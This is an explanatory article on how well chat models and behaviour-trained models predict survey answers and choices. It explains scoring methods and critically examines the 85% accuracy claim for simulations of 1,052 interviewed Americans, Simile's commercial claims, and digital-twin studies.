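# How well AI models predict what people think and do, and how chat models compare with models trained on human behaviour

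## What it means to predict a person or a population, and how it is scored

Simulating people with AI means using a model to predict what they would answer in a survey, choose in an experiment or do in a conversation. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it a question, and treats the output as a forecast of that person's answer. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions produces synthetic respondents, whose combined answers stand in for a human sample. Researchers do this mostly to save time and money. A survey can take months and thousands of dollars to run (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026, *When Synthetic Users Fail*), while a model produces output that resembles survey data in minutes.

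A "simulator" is any model used to predict people, whatever its makers built it for. Frontier chat models are the leading general-purpose assistants, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Behaviour models are trained on records of human answers and choices to predict more of them. Whether chat models predict people worse than behaviour models do, as is often claimed, depends a good deal on what the simulator has to predict and how its predictions are scored. A different scoring method can reverse the ranking of the same two models.

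### From continuing a text to answering as someone

Every chat model starts out as a base model, which its makers train only to continue text. Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), written $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which "home" is a more likely continuation than "bananas" after "Can you come", but a less likely one after "Can you eat". Simulation by prompting relies on this effect, since changing the text before a question changes the probabilities of the answers.

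Most later work builds on that paper. Argyle and colleagues took GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, and wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The backstory gave details such as the person's ideology, party, race, gender and age, and ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for. The researchers then recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name. They called the simulated respondents a "silicon sample". For 2016, GPT-3 gave an average probability of 0.432 for a Trump vote, compared with 0.477 among the human respondents.

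Few people now use a base model directly. Companies post-train it, which means training it further on example conversations and human judgements of its output until it behaves as a helpful assistant. A reasoning model gets additional training that rewards it for working through steps to a correct answer. A behaviour model is made by fine-tuning an existing model, which means continuing its training on a chosen set of data, in this case data about people. Centaur, for example, was fine-tuned on psychology experiments, and Socrates on social science surveys (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *BehaviorBench*).

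Only the last of these kinds of training is meant to make a model accurate about people. In *Position*, a review of the field, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model to please its users makes it more positive and subservient than most people, so making it more helpful can make it a worse simulator. It is unclear whether reasoning helps. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared "thinking" and ordinary versions of the same Qwen3 models on survey questions and found no consistent advantage for the thinking ones.

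Researchers have suspected since 2023 that post-training makes models worse at simulating people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models, including base models and models tuned on human feedback. One of the tuned models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically gave a single answer a probability above 0.99 on questions where Americans disagree. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) then found that simulated political opinions varied less than human ones, a result that Anthis and colleagues count among the main evidence on lack of diversity. Those models are long out of date, but Huang and colleagues still find too little variety in the frontier models of 2026.

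Researchers usually get an assistant to predict a person's answers with a persona prompt, a description of the person that precedes the question. Santurkar and colleagues tried giving the person's party or religion as the answer to an earlier survey question, giving it as a free-text reply to a biographical question, and simply telling the model to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. Chen and colleagues use a bulleted list of age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, followed by the question and its answer options. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes a series of prompts that range from a bare instruction to act as a human participant to an invented life story with relationships and routines. A persona built from one real person's own data is called a digital twin.

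Researchers can also get the answer from the model in several ways. If they can see the model's probabilities, they can read those for "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to 1. Otherwise, they ask for one answer, perhaps many times, or ask the model to write down a probability for each option.

These choices can change the results considerably. When Chen and colleagues reversed only the order of the answer options, about 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions flipped, compared with 1% when they ran the same prompt twice. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined the third study by Argyle and colleagues, which compared how strongly survey answers are associated with each other in human and simulated data. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the set-up, so a researcher who tried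 only one could have concluded that they matched poorly or well.

Persona prompts can also push answers towards stereotypes. Anthis and colleagues warn that this can happen when a prompt mentions a person's race, because the model may draw on text written about that group as well as text written by its members. Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulated answers about confidence in banks. Political views explained up to about 67% of the variation in those answers, compared with about 1.5% among real Americans.

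### Three things to predict

Suppose a city wants to know whether its residents support a new tram line. It might want to know what one particular resident will say. It might only care what share of residents will say yes or, on a graded question, how their answers spread over the scale. Or it might want to know what a leaflet about fares would do to support. These are the individual answer, the population's distribution and the treatment effect. The last is a difference between two averages:

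$$\text{effect} = \bar{y}_{\text{leaflet}} - \bar{y}_{\text{no leaflet}}$$

A simulator can do well on one of these and badly on the others. If it overstates support by ten points both with and without the leaflet, it gets both levels wrong but the effect exactly right. If true support is 60% without the leaflet and 63% with it, a simulator that predicts "yes" for every resident in both cases is right about most individuals but predicts no effect.

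Predicted effects need separate checks for direction and size, because a simulator can get the direction right and the size wrong. If three leaflets really move support by 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulator predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation between predicted and true effects is perfect, but every prediction is five times too big. That simulator would be fine for choosing the best leaflet, but it would underestimate how many people an experiment needs to detect the effect.

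In practice, a model can also get better at predicting individuals without getting better at matching the population. Wang and colleagues gave eleven models increasing amounts of information about each survey respondent. Individual predictions generally improved, with diminishing returns, but the match to the population did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Simulating more people did not solve the problem. The population results stabilised at around 50 to 100 individuals, and larger samples then reduced noise but not the systematic error.

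Argyle and colleagues wrote that their method does not imply the ability to simulate a specific individual, and they expected only the overall pattern of answers to match. Later disputes about whether silicon samples "work" have often confused predicting individuals with predicting populations.

### The scores

For individuals, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of people whose answer the simulator gets exactly right. If person $i$ answered $y_i$ and the simulator predicted $\hat{y}_i$, then over $N$ people

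$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On a ten-point scale this is harsh, since a prediction of 7 for someone who answered 8 counts the same as a prediction of 1. Mean absolute error gives credit for near misses by averaging the distance instead:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

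For populations, the main score is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the average distance that answers have to move along the scale to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. For options numbered 1 to $K$, with $F(k)$ the share of answers at option $k$ or below,

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{human}}(k)|$$

Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey answers usually have an order. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". A simulator that puts everyone on the next step, "a fair amount", is at distance 1, and one that puts everyone on "not at all" is at distance 3. Under a measure that ignores the order, both would be equally wrong. To compare questions with different numbers of options, Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by the largest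 possible distance and subtract the result from 1, so that 1 is a perfect match.

The Wasserstein distance does not depend on who gave which answer. In a city split 60/40 on the tram, a simulator could reproduce the split exactly while predicting the answers of as few as 20% of residents correctly.

Negative log-likelihood scores the probabilities themselves. It looks up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the answer the person actually chose, and charges

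$$\text{NLL}_i = -\ln p_i$$

A model that gives the real answer a probability of 0.6 scores 0.51, and one that gives it a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes get the worst ones. If the answer runs to several tokens, the researcher adds up the scores for each token, as *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) does for people's answers to programming tasks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) uses the same score to compare base models with their post-trained versions.

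Predicting more individuals correctly can make the simulated population's split less accurate. In the tram line example, suppose 60% of residents support the line, 40% oppose it, and the simulator has no information that distinguishes one resident from another. If it predicts the majority answer for everyone, it is right 60% of the time, but every simulated resident supports the line. If it draws each resident's answer at random with 60/40 odds, the simulated city has the right split, but a prediction matches the resident's actual answer only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time.

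A model's probabilities are distinct from the method a researcher uses to turn them into answers. The table compares a well-calibrated model, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, with an overconfident one, which gives it 0.99.

| Probability of "yes" | How the answer is chosen | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Mean negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | always the likelier answer | 60% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
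| 0.6 | random draw | 52% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | always the likelier answer | 60% | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| 0.99 | random draw | 59.8% | 0.39 | 1.85 |

With random draws, the overconfident model's accuracy is almost eight points higher, but its negative log-likelihood is far worse than that of a coin toss, which would score 0.69. Two groups of researchers could therefore correctly test the same two models and disagree about which predicts better. Roughly this pattern should appear if post-training makes a model more certain without teaching it anything about people.

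The trade-off comes partly from asking for one answer per person. A simulator that reports 60/40 for every resident gets the spread right when a researcher averages the probabilities, and it still scores 60% when the researcher takes the more likely answer. Chen and colleagues found this with real models, using ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They measured the gap between simulated and human distributions on a scale where 0 means identical. Across four models, the gap was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities. Accuracy changed little, going from 58.7% to 58.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 56.3% to 58.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

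### What a score has to beat

An accuracy of 60% is hard to interpret unless we know how easy the questions were. The lowest baseline is random guessing, which gets one in four right on a question with four options. The next is predicting the most common answer for everyone. For mean absolute error, the equivalent is predicting the survey average for everyone. Higher baselines come from simple statistical models that learn from real respondents how answers vary with age, education or party.

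Chen and colleagues built several such baselines on one half of the human respondents and tested them on the other half. The main one is a lookup table that returns the usual answer among people with the same demographics. On the General Social Survey questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, was right 62.2% of the time. The best of the four language models tied the table. On the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries and often uses ten-point scales, the table was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 23.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with single answers.

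Much of that second gap, in which Sonnet was 15 points less accurate than the table, comes from exact-match scoring. The gap looks much smaller when the same simulator is scored in other ways on the same survey. By mean absolute error, Sonnet was off by 1.84 scale points and the table by 1.74. Their negative log-likelihoods were closer still, at 1.88 and 1.85. The table did better on every measure, so the conclusion holds for the four models tested, though none of them is near the frontier at the end of 2026.

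Comparing a simulator with the lookup table may be unfair, because the table draws on thousands of real answers to the question it predicts, and a company that had those answers might not need a simulator. For this reason *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) rejects majority answers and demographic tables as baselines, and compares each simulator with the same model given no information about the respondent. That comparison shows what the persona adds, but not whether the simulator predicts an individual better than ordinary demographics would, which is what the lookup table tests. The comparison with the uninformed model matters to someone planning a survey on a new topic, while anyone claiming to predict individuals has to beat the lookup table.

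In the 2020 data, the votes that Argyle and colleagues predicted with GPT-3 matched the reported votes of 97% of strong partisans and 53% of pure independents. The backstories given to GPT-3 stated each person's party, so a rule that assigned all voters to the party they named would presumably also do very well on strong partisans. GPT-3 did little better than chance on independents, for whom that rule makes no prediction.

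A simulator can't reasonably be expected to score perfectly. Someone who takes the same survey twice, two weeks apart, will change a fair number of answers, and a simulator can't be expected to predict which ones. Two samples from the same population also never match exactly. Huang and colleagues resample the human answers to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two such samples, and treat it as the lowest distance a simulator can be expected to reach.

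In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), participants answered everything twice, two weeks apart. In the current version of the study, guessing at random gets 35% of the General Social Survey questions right, and always choosing the most common answer gets 59.3%. Boosted decision trees, a statistical method that combines many small if-then rules, get 72.6%. Participants' second answers match their first 79.5% of the time. This leaves about 20 points, between the most common answer and the participants' own consistency, for measuring how well a simulator predicts individuals. On personality traits, scored from 1 to 5, random answers are off by 0.95 on average, the sample mean by 0.65 and the participants' own second answers by 0.30.

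Normalised accuracy builds the retest into the score:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{model's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with their own earlier answers}}$$

The widely quoted figure of 85% for simulated Americans is such a ratio. The first version of the study divided 68.85% accuracy by 81.25% self-agreement. Dividing this way makes results comparable between questions people answer consistently and questions they don't. It also raises every score, including those of predictors that use no information about the individual. Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 0.75 on the current version's figures.

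Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1.0. Suppose a person answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, more or less at random. Two of their answers will agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). A simulator that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is $0.80 / 0.68 \approx 1.18$.

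## The 1,052 interviewed Americans and Simile's 85 per cent claim

The best-known normalised accuracy is the 85% that Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported in November 2024 for simulations of 1,052 Americans. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a frontier chat model, without training it further, and gave it a great deal of information about each person. Park, who led the study at Stanford University, has since founded Simile with his co-authors Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein to sell simulations of people. Simile raised more than $300 million in 2026 and reached a valuation of $2 billion, according to Turing Post. Park now treats 85% as the level a useful simulator should reach and says that frontier chat models fall far below it, although his own study reached it with one.

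### How the researchers built the simulations

Bovitz, a survey firm, recruited adults from an online panel, with quotas for characteristics such as age, gender, race, region and education. Bovitz counted 1,458 people who finished the first session. The study covers the 1,052 who also finished a second session two weeks later. They earned $60 for the first session and $30 for the second, plus a small bonus that depended on their choices in the games.

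The original paper called this a representative sample. Park and colleagues have since rewritten the paper as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which instead describes the participants as an opt-in sample that approximates the adult population. For example, only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%.

Each participant first talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. To avoid picking questions that suited their tests, the researchers used a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, a sociological interview study. It starts with the person's life story, then covers family, neighbourhood, work, health, money, politics, race and the police. Software transcribed the answers, and the system used GPT-4o to choose whether to follow up or move on. The script had 99 questions, the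 interviewer added about 82 follow-ups on average, and participants spoke about 6,500 words.

The participants then did four kinds of task:

- 177 questions from the General Social Survey
- a 44-item questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism)
- five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to give to a stranger
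- five experiments from published psychology and management research, in which the researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of a scenario

Two weeks later they did all of this again, apart from the interview.

To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues first had GPT-4o read the transcript four times, as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and write up to 20 observations each time. For each survey question, GPT-4o chose the expert whose notes were most relevant. The researchers then gave it the full transcript, those notes and the question. It had to describe the kind of person who would choose each option, consider why this participant might choose it, weigh the options and pick one. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the participant's answer from the first session.

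For comparison, the researchers ran GPT-4o with much less information. They gave one set of simulations only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology, and another only a short paragraph the person had written about themselves.

### What the 85% measures

When given the interviews, GPT-4o matched participants' answers 68.85% of the time. Participants matched their own answers 81.25% of the time when asked again, and dividing the first figure by the second gives the ratio of 0.85. The ratio was 0.71 with demographics alone and 0.70 with the self-description. So the interviews added 0.14 or 0.15 to a ratio that was already about 0.7 when the model had very little information about each person.

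A score of 0.7 is no better than you would get by giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question. In the current version of the study, GPT-4o with demographics is right 56.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for that rule. The rule has an advantage because it is based on the same answers it is used to predict. But when Park and colleagues took the most common answers from the public 2022 survey instead, which they could do for 132 questions, the rule was still right 56.3% of the time.

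The interviews also contained some of the survey answers. The first version said that the interview script overlapped with the survey in theme but did not include its specific questions. When the researchers later compared every survey question with every question in the script, they found near-duplicates of 27 survey questions, including those on the participant's party, race, sex and marital status. They dropped those 27 and rescored the remaining 150. GPT-4o's raw agreement fell from 68.85% to 65.6%, but people's agreement with themselves also fell, to 79.5%, so the ratio fell only from 0.85 to 0.83.

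Some answers remain in the transcripts even after this correction. Park and colleagues had a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, search the interviews of 200 participants for answers to the 150 questions. It found that participants had stated the answer to about 10% of the questions in their interviews and implied the answer to another 31%. For example, a person who mentions 17 years on disability benefits presumably has no supervisor at work. I don't think using such hints is a flaw in the simulations, since interviews are meant to provide them, but the accuracy does depend on whether the interview covered the topic. Opus found a stated or implied answer for 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but for only about a quarter of those about political and social attitudes.

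The scores for personality and the economic games need more careful interpretation. The normalised score for personality was 0.80. Park and colleagues based it on correlations between each person's five predicted traits and their five measured ones. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a simulator can achieve a high correlation by predicting the typical pattern of traits for everyone. Predicting which people are more agreeable than others is harder. On that measure, even Claude Opus 5.5 with the interviews reaches a correlation of only 0.56, while participants' two sets of answers correlate at 0.86.

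The games show the same problem more clearly. The first version of the study reported a normalised correlation of 0.66, but that score mostly reflects knowing which games lead people to hand over more money. Within a single game, Opus's predictions of who gives more had an average correlation of 0.11 with what people did, compared with 0.44 between participants' original choices and their choices when retested. In both versions of the study, simulations with interviews had about the same average error on the games as simulations with only demographics.

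The first version reported a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real effect sizes across five experiments. The human participants reproduced the published result in four of the experiments, and the simulations reproduced the same four. However, the 0.98 depended largely on one experiment, whose human effect was listed as 9.45 while the others were all below 1. Without that experiment, the correlation is about 0.75. The current version gives its human effect as 0.41 instead of 9.45. The simulated effects were also far too large. For instance, in an experiment on whether people see intervening in a friends' conflict as worthwhile, the effect was 0.90 among participants and 2.98 in the simulations.

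### Shorter interviews and survey answers

Most of the benefit remains with much less than two hours of conversation. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, normalised accuracy on the survey fell from 0.85 to 0.79, still well above the 0.71 for demographics. When they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell only to 0.83, so the simulator was mainly using the facts people mentioned, not how they spoke. Opus 5.5 shows the same pattern. Its raw accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1% after the deletion and to 68.7% with summaries.

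In the current version of the paper, simulations built from survey answers do about as well as those built from interviews, at 64.9% against 65.6% for GPT-4o and 69.3% against 69.4% for Opus. The first version concluded that interviews work better, partly because simulations of 100 participants built from their other survey, personality and game answers scored only 0.76. The results probably differ because the first test withheld every answer in the same category as the target question, while the newer one withholds only the answers the simulator has to predict. For example, a simulator predicting someone's view of premarital sex now has access to their view of sex between teenagers.

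Giving Opus both kinds of data raises its accuracy to 72.8%. Interviews help more with background and work, while survey answers help more with attitudes.

### Gaps between racial and ideological groups

A simulator can be accurate on average but work well for some groups and badly for others. Park and colleagues measured this gap by subtracting the accuracy for the worst-predicted group from the accuracy for the best-predicted one. With GPT-4o, interviews reduced the gap between ideological groups from 12.35 points to 7.85, and the gap between racial groups from 3.33 points to 2.08. In their abstract, they presented this as a reduction in bias.

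With Opus 5.5 the result for race reverses, and the racial gap is larger with interviews (3.6 points) than with demographics (1.8). The ideological gap is 6.9 points with interviews and 7.9 with demographics, a difference that could be due to chance. Only adding survey answers clearly narrows the ideological gap, to 4.5 points with surveys alone and 5.2 with surveys and interviews together.

A gap like this may come from the participants rather than the simulator. Their own consistency over two weeks differed by 3.7 points between racial groups and 5.2 points between ideological groups, so people in some groups are harder to predict. But the claim that interviews reduce racial bias in accuracy depended on the model and does not hold for the newer one.

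### What Park says about frontier models

Park argued for specially trained models in August 2026 in *Simulation*, an episode of the AI engineering podcast Latent Space. He said frontier models' performance at predicting people falls to 20 or 30% in some cases, especially for niche populations on the topics Simile's customers care about. He put it at around 50 to 60% for the general public. He said nobody would want to base a decision on that, but customers get excited if Simile can raise it to 85%.

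Park gave two main reasons for the shortfall. First, chat models are trained on web text, which mostly records the attitudes people choose to express and relatively little of what they do offline. Second, the labs have a different goal. They pay programmers and scientists for data that makes models better at reasoning, while Simile wants a model that makes the same mistakes its subjects make. Park gave the example of his walk home from Stanford. A chat model would probably suggest a car or a bus, but he liked to walk for 40 minutes because it helped him think. In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, he compared frontier models, which are good at problems with right answers, to a computer's central processor. He compared Simile's model, which is built for the diversity of people's values and tastes, to a graphics processor.

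Park also argued that prompting has limits. If a model already understands how people behave, a description of the person and the situation should be enough. If it doesn't, he thinks its developers have to change the model itself through further training. Simile collects three kinds of data for this:

- **Interviews**, which begin with the same request for a life story as the Stanford study and supply details that are hard to guess from demographics.
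- **Observed behaviour**, such as purchase records, which shows what people usually do.
- **Randomised trials**, in which Simile changes one thing and sees how behaviour changes. Some take place in an online shop where participants receive what they buy, so that their choices have real consequences.

Park considers the trials most important because customers usually want to know what would change an outcome. A company that hears its sales will fall in six months, for example, needs to know what to do about it.

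Simile trains two models on such data, one for individuals and one for populations. Both take a description of a person or group, along with whatever they are supposed to respond to. Park did not say which model the 85% target applies to.

### Why the figures cannot be compared

Park did not name the dataset, measure or model behind the 20–30% and 50–60% figures. The 85% from the Stanford study is a ratio, and the simulator that achieved it could draw on a two-hour interview. If the lower figures are plain accuracy, he was comparing raw scores with a normalised one.

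The difference is large in Park and colleagues' results on the 150 remaining questions. In the table, the normalised scores for the most common answer and for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, are ratios of the two averages. The other scores are the study's own and average each person's ratio, which gives very slightly higher results.

| Simulator | Information about the person | Raw agreement | Normalised |
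|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | none | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | demographics | 56.2% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | interview | 65.6% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | demographics | 60.4% | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | interview | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no fine-tuning | interview and survey answers | 69.0% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 0.95 |

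Given only demographics, the two chat models have raw scores of 56% and 60%, close to Park's 50–60% for the general public, so he may have had results like these in mind. After normalisation the same simulations score 0.71 and 0.77, which closes most of the apparent gap to 85% without any change in the model. A raw accuracy of 85% isn't a realistic target on these questions, because people repeat their own answers only 79.5% of the time.

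The 20–30% figure is harder to interpret. Random guessing gets 35% of these questions right, so a frontier model at 20–30% would do worse than chance. Park was presumably thinking of questions with more answer options, or of some other measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did score that low on ten-point scales in the World Values Survey, where even the lookup table built from real answers was right less than 40% of the time. Without knowing the questions, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 50–60% to 20–30% comes from the niche population and how much from a harder test. Settling that requires independent evidence on small groups, which a later section covers.

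Opus 5.5, a frontier chat model, has already exceeded 85% on the one test where the meaning of that figure is clear. It scores 0.88 when given the interviews and 0.92 when also given survey answers, with no training on the other participants.

### Whether his reasons hold up

Comparing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 is a rough test of whether training models for correct answers makes them worse at predicting people. Opus is a much stronger reasoner, and its accuracy in predicting individual survey answers is about four points higher, both with demographics and with interviews, even though GPT-4o also had the expert notes and step-by-step instructions. The models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so this does not show that reasoning training helps. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that such training ruins models' ability to predict survey answers.

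Other measures support Park's argument more. Opus is no more accurate than GPT-4o on the economic games when both have the interviews. Opus also makes the population look too uniform. When it has only demographics, its answers to graded survey questions have just 70% of the spread of people's answers, a problem that Park and colleagues barely saw with GPT-4o. Adding interviews and survey answers raises this to 87%.

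Too much rationality only partly explains the errors in the games, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. People cooperated 64% of the time, while Opus, given their demographics, cooperated 98%. In the trust game, a player can send money to a partner, the researchers triple it, and the partner decides how much to return. Partners returned enough that sending everything earned the most, but Opus sent 54% of the money, while people sent 68%. With no information about the person, Opus sends half the money in the trust game, gives half to the common pot in a public goods game and always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. These look more like stock answers than attempts to maximise earnings.

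The games are also relevant to Park's point about what people say and what they do. Interviews and survey answers are both things people say, and they improved predictions of other things people say, but not of choices with money at stake. This is a decent argument for collecting data on behaviour, as Simile does, but it also means the 85% is a score for predicting survey answers, from which we can learn little about behaviour.

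### Evidence for a specially trained model

In the same study, Park and colleagues tested whether training helps by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on the interviews, survey answers, game choices and experiment responses of four-fifths of the participants. They tested the model on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had tested everyone. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the survey from 69.0% to 75.2%, 2.5 points above Opus with the same information. The fine-tuned model also matched the population better, with an average Wasserstein distance of 0.12, against 0.16 for Opus.

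Here the behaviour model did beat a frontier chat model, both on individual survey answers and on distributions. But it was trained on around 840 other people's answers to the same questions it was predicting, and a company testing a new product would not have such answers. When the researchers fine-tuned it with only demographics as background, it reached 62.2%, so training could not replace knowledge of the person. On personality it was slightly behind Opus, with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.86. On the games it had a lower average error, but it achieved this by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

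Park described Simile's simulated people as usable in any domain, which is a much harder standard to meet than predicting new people's answers to familiar questions. Park and some of his co-authors have also trained a model on a large collection of published experiments (described in the section on Socrates), which comes closer to testing that standard. But he told Latent Space that Simile does not sell that model.

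The model Simile sells appears to have no published validation. In its February 2026 funding announcement, *The Simulation Company*, Simile wrote that it was still developing a foundation model to predict behaviour in any situation, and it gave no accuracy figures. By August, Park was saying that Simile trains its own model and sees early signs of predictable gains from more human data and computing power, but he gave no figures for them. When a host asked how the company checks its simulations, and how different an ordinary chat model's answers would be, he cited the study of 1,052 people.

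That study cannot substitute for a test of Simile's product. Its participants agreed only to academic use of their data, and Park and colleagues say that nobody has used the interviews or simulations commercially. They also disclose that Park, Liang and Bernstein co-founded Simile and that another author, Robb Willer, holds equity in it, although the study's design, data collection and first analyses predate the company. The podcast's show notes credit Simile with "85–99% accuracy vs human focus groups" but give no source for the figure.

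## Digital twins of survey panel members

Park and colleagues tested their simulations mainly on questions from a long-established survey, but companies usually want to know how people will react to something new. A group based at Columbia Business School has tested digital twins on that harder task, as *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported in Science News. The twins' answers were fairly close to people's real answers on average, but mostly because a generic guess is also fairly close.

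### 500 old answers and 19 new studies

The twins came from a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which contains more than 2,000 Americans' answers to 500 questions. Each person took about two and a half hours to answer them, over four sessions. There were 279 questions from personality tests, 85 testing cognitive ability, 48 from classic experiments on biases in judgement, 40 about buying products at given prices, 34 about economic preferences and 14 about demographics.

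In the first test of these twins, Toubia and colleagues reported 72% accuracy, or 88% after normalisation, slightly above Park's 85%. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects, and the tasks were well known, so they may have been in the model's training data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that a good match on one set of tasks cannot rule out systematic errors on another.

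Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore ran 19 more studies with the same panel for *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. Some repeated published studies, and others were unpublished or newly designed. The researchers asked, for example, whether people would share a news article, how intrusive they found online advertising, and whether they would want to work for a company that uses algorithms to hire. They registered 164 outcomes in advance. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release for the paper's publication in Science Advances, 1,784 people took part.

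To make each twin, the researchers gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI chat model from April 2025, the person's answers to all 500 questions, about 128,000 characters in total. They then gave it the whole new survey and told it to answer as that person, allowing for human biases and limitations. They did not train the model for their main test.

### High accuracy with low correlation

Peng and colleagues turned the mean absolute error into an accuracy score on which 1 is perfect:

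$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between twin and person}}{\text{length of the scale}}$$

The twins scored 0.748 on this measure. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' and the people's answers, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. The average correlation was only 0.197.

To see how both can be true, imagine five people who answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. Their answers are 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7.

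| Twins | Their answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give the usual answer | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Right order, but two points too low | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 1 |

The first set of twins has no information about any individual, but it is accurate because most people answer alike. The second set always ranks people in the right order but is much less accurate. A correlation is undefined when all the twins give the same answer, but Peng and colleagues count it as 0.

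The twins' accuracy of 0.748 should therefore be compared with the 0.629 that random answers scored in the same studies. The panel members' agreement with themselves when retested was 0.817, but that figure comes from the earlier tasks because nobody retested them on the new ones. Dividing by 0.817 gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.92 for the twins and 0.77 for random answers.

Although the correlation was low, the twins' answers did carry some information: it was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and significantly so for 128. But a correlation of 0.2 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. How bad this is depends on how consistently people would have answered the new questions a second time. If they were as inconsistent as the players of Park and colleagues' economic games, the highest achievable correlation would be well below 1.

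### What the 500 answers added

Peng and colleagues also ran the same studies with GPT-4.1, once with only the 14 demographic facts about each person and once with no information about them. Twins given the full set of answers were only slightly more accurate than those given only demographics, and in the first version of the analysis the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.37). The gain in accuracy over no information was also very small. The full set of answers improved correlation much more clearly than accuracy.

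The difference is especially clear for a question about how much people felt a lack of control. With demographics, the correlation was 0.105 and accuracy was 0.892. With all 500 answers, the correlation rose to 0.555, but accuracy rose only to 0.907. The extra information helped GPT-4.1 work out who felt less in control than others, but hardly helped it predict the number each person would choose. Such predictions would help a company decide which customers to approach first, but would be much less useful for estimating how many will buy.

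The extra information did not improve the predicted population averages, which were off by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error you would expect from asking only ten people. The extra information did make the twins' answers more varied, but they still varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. For instance, almost all of the twins said their father had only finished high school.

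The researchers also measured the average distance between the twins' answers and other sets of answers, as a share of the scale. It was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 with demographics, 0.18 for GPT-4.1 with no information, and 0.25 for the real person. They concluded that a twin resembles a generic chat model more than it resembles its human. That is correct, but the comparison is a bit harsh because people's answers to the earlier tasks were 0.18 away from their previous answers, so even a very good twin would be some distance from its human.

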